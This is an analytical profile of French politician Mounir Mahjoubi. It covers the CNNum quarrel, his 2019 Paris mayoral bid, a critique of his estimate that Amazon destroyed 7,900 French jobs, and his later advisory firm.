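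Their doubts were reasonable. Mahjoubi had promised that anyone who could not use a website would still be able to see a person, but it is easier to budget for savings than to keep counters open. In January 2019, while he was still in office, the Défenseur des droits, France's official ombudsman, warned that the move online was cutting some people off from their rights, and asked for a law guaranteeing an alternative to online access. In 2022, the target year, the ombudsman reviewed the subject again and found people still in serious difficulty.

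### Work he inherited

The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation, its main law on personal data, in 2016, before Mahjoubi took office. Its rules began to apply in May 2018, during his term, which probably explains why profiles of him sometimes mistakenly credit him with the law.

He also inherited the Digital Republic Act of October 2016, the work of his predecessor Axelle Lemaire. A year after the vote, La Raudière complained that half of the decrees needed to apply it were missing. Mahjoubi said they were all among the unfinished business he found on his arrival. He had published several, on how openly and fairly online platforms treat their users, and was consulting the people affected by the rest.

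Mahjoubi championed French Tech Diversité and arranged to expand it beyond its first 35 start-ups, but by his own account it had begun the year before. The programme gave founders from poor neighbourhoods money to live on and a place to work while they started a company, which public funds had not previously allowed.

Mahjoubi can more fairly be credited with the help for small firms, which grew out of his work at CNNum, but his targets were erratic. In September 2017 he wanted nearly 100,000 small businesses to take a first digital step, such as putting a catalogue online, within a year. A month later he was hoping for one or two million within a year or two.

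### The quarrel with CNNum

In December 2017 the government rewrote the rules of CNNum and appointed 30 new members, with Marie Ekeland as president. One of them was Rokhaya Diallo, a journalist and anti-racism campaigner who had spoken of "state racism" in France. Politicians on the right protested, and within days Mahjoubi asked Ekeland to change the membership. She refused and resigned on 19 December. Twenty-eight of the other 29 members left with her.

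Mahjoubi argued that the council needed calm to do its job and that the row over its members was getting in the way. This was plausible, since an advisory council depends on people listening to it. Ekeland objected to the system itself. In her resignation letter, she called the way the council was appointed and run confusing and said it could not guarantee independence.

She had the better case. Governments had always chosen the members, but when a government withdraws an appointee under political pressure, the other members learn that they may be removed too if they cause embarrassment. Mahjoubi should have understood this better than most, because the council had publicly fought the Interior Ministry over the TES file when he chaired it.

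The CNNum had no working membership for five months, until the government appointed a new council under Salwa Toko at the end of May 2018. Mahjoubi gave it its first big task, a national consultation on how to regulate online platforms, which it took up at its meeting of 4 July. Toko gave him the first results in February 2019. In 2019 the new members proved independent enough to oppose the government's plans for people who work through apps such as delivery platforms, and to criticise an LREM deputy's bill against online hate.

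## What came of his Paris bid, his years as a deputy and his return to business?

On 6 March 2019, while still Secretary of State, Mahjoubi announced that he wanted to be LREM's candidate for mayor of Paris in the election a year later. LREM had good reason to think it could win, because it had taken 12 of the city's 18 parliamentary seats in 2017 and many Parisians blamed the Socialist mayor, Anne Hidalgo, for dirty streets. This also drew other contenders, and Mahjoubi was one of six LREM politicians seeking the nomination, as Benabou reported in *Moroccan-French Mounir Mahjoubi Runs for Paris Municipal Elections* (2019).

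### The Paris bid

Mahjoubi's first priority was housing for homeless people. He also worried about how many people leave Paris after having their first child. He said the city had given his parents a chance when they arrived in the 1970s. In the weeks before his announcement, he went out to debate the yellow vests, who had been protesting across France since November 2018, while other politicians stayed off the streets.

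Homelessness was not an obvious issue for winning votes. In BVA's June poll, *Etat des lieux à Paris à moins d'un an des élections municipales* (2019), 52 percent of registered voters put cleanliness among the city's priorities, while only 27 percent named housing and 13 percent social services.

He left the government on 27 March to concentrate on the race. Benjamin Griveaux, the government's spokesman and a long-standing Macron loyalist, resigned the same day to seek the same nomination.

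Griveaux was ahead from the start. At the end of March the pollster Elabe put an LREM list led by Mahjoubi at 14 or 17.5 percent, depending on who led the conservatives, and one led by Griveaux at 21 or 23 percent. The gap was smaller in June, when BVA found 22 percent for a list led by Mahjoubi and 25 percent for one led by either Griveaux or Cédric Villani. Hidalgo had 21 percent in all three cases, so Mahjoubi might have come first too. But the margin of error was almost three points, too large to separate the three LREM candidates with confidence.

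Other answers in the same poll were worse for him. When BVA asked which of eight possible LREM candidates would make the best mayor, 5 percent chose Mahjoubi, against 10 percent for Griveaux and 8 percent for Villani. The prime minister, Édouard Philippe, came first with 15 percent, though he wasn't running. Among people who knew each man well enough to have an opinion, 43 percent thought well of Mahjoubi and 59 percent thought well of Villani. Obscurity alone doesn't explain Mahjoubi's weaker result, since 39 percent didn't know him well enough to have an opinion, compared with 43 percent for Villani.

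Between that poll and LREM's decision on 10 July, Mahjoubi withdrew and backed Villani. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La bataille de Paris*, a column from the time, counts him among Villani's supporters but gives no reason. The polls are one obvious possibility. Villani was also a natural choice, since the two had launched the AI strategy together. And Villani wanted Parisians, rather than the president, to choose the candidate, which would have suited anyone who was not the president's favourite.

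Mahjoubi did not become his party's candidate for mayor of Paris. A party committee chose Griveaux without a vote by ordinary members, which critics called undemocratic, according to Bernama's *Macron party picks loyalist to run for Paris mayor next year* (2019). Villani conceded before the announcement and said the choice had been "known long in advance". This was probably fair, since Griveaux had started with Macron's support and had fought to prevent a primary. Mahjoubi would therefore have needed a very large poll lead to have a chance.

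Villani ran anyway. In a September letter to LREM members, Griveaux complained that Villani had not answered his offer to work together, Research Professional News reported. In January 2020 Macron asked Villani to stand aside. Villani refused, and the party expelled him.

On 14 February 2020, a month before the vote, Griveaux withdrew after a Russian performance artist published his compromising private messages online. The National's *France* (2020) named Mahjoubi among the possible replacements, along with the health minister, Agnès Buzyn. Mahjoubi's support for Villani the previous summer had apparently not ruined his standing in the party. Buzyn became the candidate two days later. She won 18 percent in the first round and Villani won 7 percent. Their combined share was about what BVA had found for a single LREM list in June. Hidalgo finished comfortably ahead of both and kept her post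 after the second round.

### The Amazon note

Back in the National Assembly from April 2019, Mahjoubi sat on the foreign affairs committee and published analysis notes under his own name on subjects closer to his old job. *Amazon : vers l'infini et Pôle emploi !* came out in November 2019, just before the Christmas shopping season. The title plays on Buzz Lightyear's catchphrase in *Toy Story* and the name of the French job centre. In the subtitle, he calls Amazon a machine that destroys 7,900 jobs in France.

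Amazon kept its French sales secret and booked them through a subsidiary in Luxembourg, together with its sales in the rest of Europe. So Mahjoubi used an estimate by Kantar Worldpanel, a market research firm that tracks the purchases of 12,000 French consumers. Kantar put sales on Amazon's French site at 6.6 billion euros in 2018, or 5.5 billion before VAT. Amazon itself made about half of these sales, and independent sellers on its marketplace made the rest.

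Next he worked out how much traditional shops sell per employee. He used official figures for shops that sell the same kinds of goods as Amazon, such as clothes, books, electronics and household equipment, and left out food, medical goods and fuel. In 2017 these shops had sales of 127.2 billion euros and employed 468,251 full-time equivalents (FTE), a measure that counts part-time jobs as fractions of full-time ones. That is about 272,000 euros per FTE.

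At that rate, shops would have needed 20,239 full-time-equivalent workers to sell what people bought on Amazon. Mahjoubi then subtracted the jobs at Amazon's logistics arm and at the independent sellers.

| | Amazon's own sales | Independent sellers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales in 2018, before VAT (€ billion) | 2.83 | 2.67 | 5.50 |
| Shop jobs these sales would support (FTE) | 10,412 | 9,827 | 20,239 |
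| Jobs at Amazon's logistics arm or the sellers (FTE) | 4,737 | 7,600 | 12,337 |
| Net loss (FTE, rounded) | 5,700 | 2,200 | 7,900 |

The arithmetic is correct, but it rests on the assumption that shops lose one euro of sales for every euro spent on Amazon. Mahjoubi states this assumption in his annex but offers no evidence for it. It can't be quite true, because some customers would otherwise have ordered from another website, and some would not have bought the item at all.

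A calculation that is not in his note shows how much this matters. The 12,337 jobs at Amazon and its sellers are 61 percent of the 20,239 shop jobs, so the net loss would disappear if only 61 percent of Amazon's sales replaced sales in shops. At 80 percent, the net loss would be about 3,900 jobs, and at 50 percent there would be a net gain of about 2,200. These estimates somewhat favor Amazon, because they assume that its remaining sales eliminated no jobs elsewhere. Sales taken from Cdiscount, Amazon's largest French rival online, also reduce the work at Cdiscount.

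Using an average has another problem. A shop that loses a tenth of its customers still needs someone at the till, so it may not cut a tenth of its staff, at least until it closes.

Mahjoubi made other choices that favoured Amazon. The company said that its marketplace had created 10,000 jobs at independent sellers, but it did not explain how it had counted them. Mahjoubi doubted the figure, since most of these businesses also sold elsewhere and would have survived without Amazon. He used it because he had nothing better, after cutting it by 24 percent to convert it to full-time equivalents. Without these jobs, his estimate of net job losses would almost double to 15,500.

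On the other hand, he left several groups of workers out of his total. Amazon's six smaller French companies had almost 900 staff, and other firms employed drivers to deliver its parcels. Amazon had also announced 7,500 temporary jobs for Christmas 2018, but if each person worked full time for six weeks, these would come to fewer than 900 full-time equivalents over the year.

So 7,900 is a rough figure in the middle of a wide range. Mahjoubi was right to say Amazon had "potentially" destroyed shop jobs, and he should have kept that word in the subtitle.

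He found some support in a 2016 estimate by the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a US group that campaigns for local businesses, that shops lost about two jobs for each one at Amazon. His own ratio was 2.2 for the logistics arm alone and 1.9 for all of Amazon's French companies.

### Later estimates

Two economists, Florence Mouradian and Ano Kuhanathan, approached the question differently in a November 2020 study for the firm Kavala Capital. They used past statistics to estimate how employment in shops and wholesalers had changed as more households bought online, so they did not need to assume that each online sale replaced one in a shop. They concluded that online shopping had eliminated 82,000 more jobs in France than it had created between 2009 and 2018.

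Les Amis de la Terre, an environmental group that campaigns against Amazon's expansion, repeated the exercise with data for 2019. In its *E-commerce et emploi*, the net loss since 2009 reaches 85,000 jobs. Retailers lost 122,400, but wholesalers gained some. In 2019 clothing was the worst-hit branch, and most of the jobs lost in retail were in firms with fewer than 20 employees.

These figures cover all online shopping over a decade, so they cannot confirm a number for Amazon in 2018, but they do make a net loss of jobs more likely. Amazon had about 17 percent of French online sales of manufactured goods, according to the market data in Mahjoubi's note, and 17 percent of 85,000 is roughly 14,000. The comparison is crude because Amazon may destroy more or fewer jobs per euro of sales than its competitors. But it suggests that Mahjoubi's figure was not wildly exaggerated and may even have been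 low.

His party, LREM, did not act on such estimates. Les Amis de la Terre complained that in 2021 the party used its majority to defeat amendments to restrict online retailers' warehouses, although every other group in the Assembly wanted some regulation.

### Warehouse workers and machines

Amazon's logistics arm sold about 600,000 euros' worth of goods per employee, more than twice as much as a shop. Mahjoubi attributed this to strict management, extensive automation and a loss of human contact in buying and selling. He accepted that the system was efficient but objected to its effect on people who repeated the same timed movements all day.

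His main evidence was an early 2018 audit of Amazon's warehouse at Montélimar, in the south-east. The staff health and safety committee had requested it after warnings from the company doctor and the regional health insurance fund. The consultants drew on interviews and statements from 256 employees, and 44 percent of those questioned had seen their doctor about a work-related problem. Illness and accidents took up between 6.1 and 9.8 percent of working time in 2017, against a usual warning level of 4.5 percent. This is serious evidence, but it covers only one of Amazon's roughly 20 sites in France.

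On automation, Mahjoubi wrote only that Amazon already regarded its order pickers as robots and would replace them with autonomous machines in the future. He gave no date or figures, and his claim was less careful than the France Stratégie study he had co-commissioned as a minister.

His employment estimate does not include future automation either. Using his figures, if machines allowed the logistics arm to sell the same amount with half the staff, almost 2,400 more jobs would go and the net loss would rise to about 10,300. Shops would lose no more jobs than before, but Amazon would offset fewer of those losses.

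Mahjoubi called online shopping an excellent thing and did not want to stop it. He proposed no new tax or law in the note. He asked people to buy from the websites of small French firms, which he considered more humane, and launched a second edition of *Noël des PME*, an online Christmas directory of such businesses. Mahjoubi, who had co-founded La Ruche qui dit Oui, compared this with the growing taste for organic food and short supply chains.

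He did not discuss whether following his advice could also destroy jobs in shops. By his own figures, independent sellers on Amazon's marketplace sold 351,000 euros' worth of goods per job, so each job there replaced about 1.3 jobs in shops. If small firms' own websites sell a similar amount per job, moving purchases from Amazon to those sites would save some jobs, but moving purchases from shops would still destroy some. His advice therefore makes more sense for people who already buy from Amazon than for people who still go to shops.

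### The hearing of December 2020

Mahjoubi returned to the subject at a parliamentary hearing in December 2020. The head of Amazon's French business said the company had sales of 5.7 billion euros in France in 2019 and paid the French state 420 million. Mahjoubi accused the executive of "taking the piss".

The objection was rudely put but reasonable. A company's total payments to the state can include payroll charges and VAT, which customers pay, so the total is a poor guide to the tax on its profits. Amazon booked French sales in Luxembourg, which made that tax especially hard for an outsider to judge.

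The sales figure was useful, however. Mahjoubi had used a survey of shoppers to estimate 2018 sales on the French site at 5.5 billion euros. His estimate was about right if Amazon's figure also included sales by independent sellers, which is not certain.

### Back to business

Mahjoubi did not stand in the June 2022 parliamentary election, ending his five years in national politics. Sarah Legrain, of the left-wing party La France Insoumise, won his seat.

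In 2024 he founded Matin Partners, which advises on mergers and acquisitions in cybersecurity and AI. Such firms help clients find a company to buy, or a buyer for their own, and negotiate the price and terms. He had dealt with both fields as a campaign director and minister, but had never been a specialist in either.
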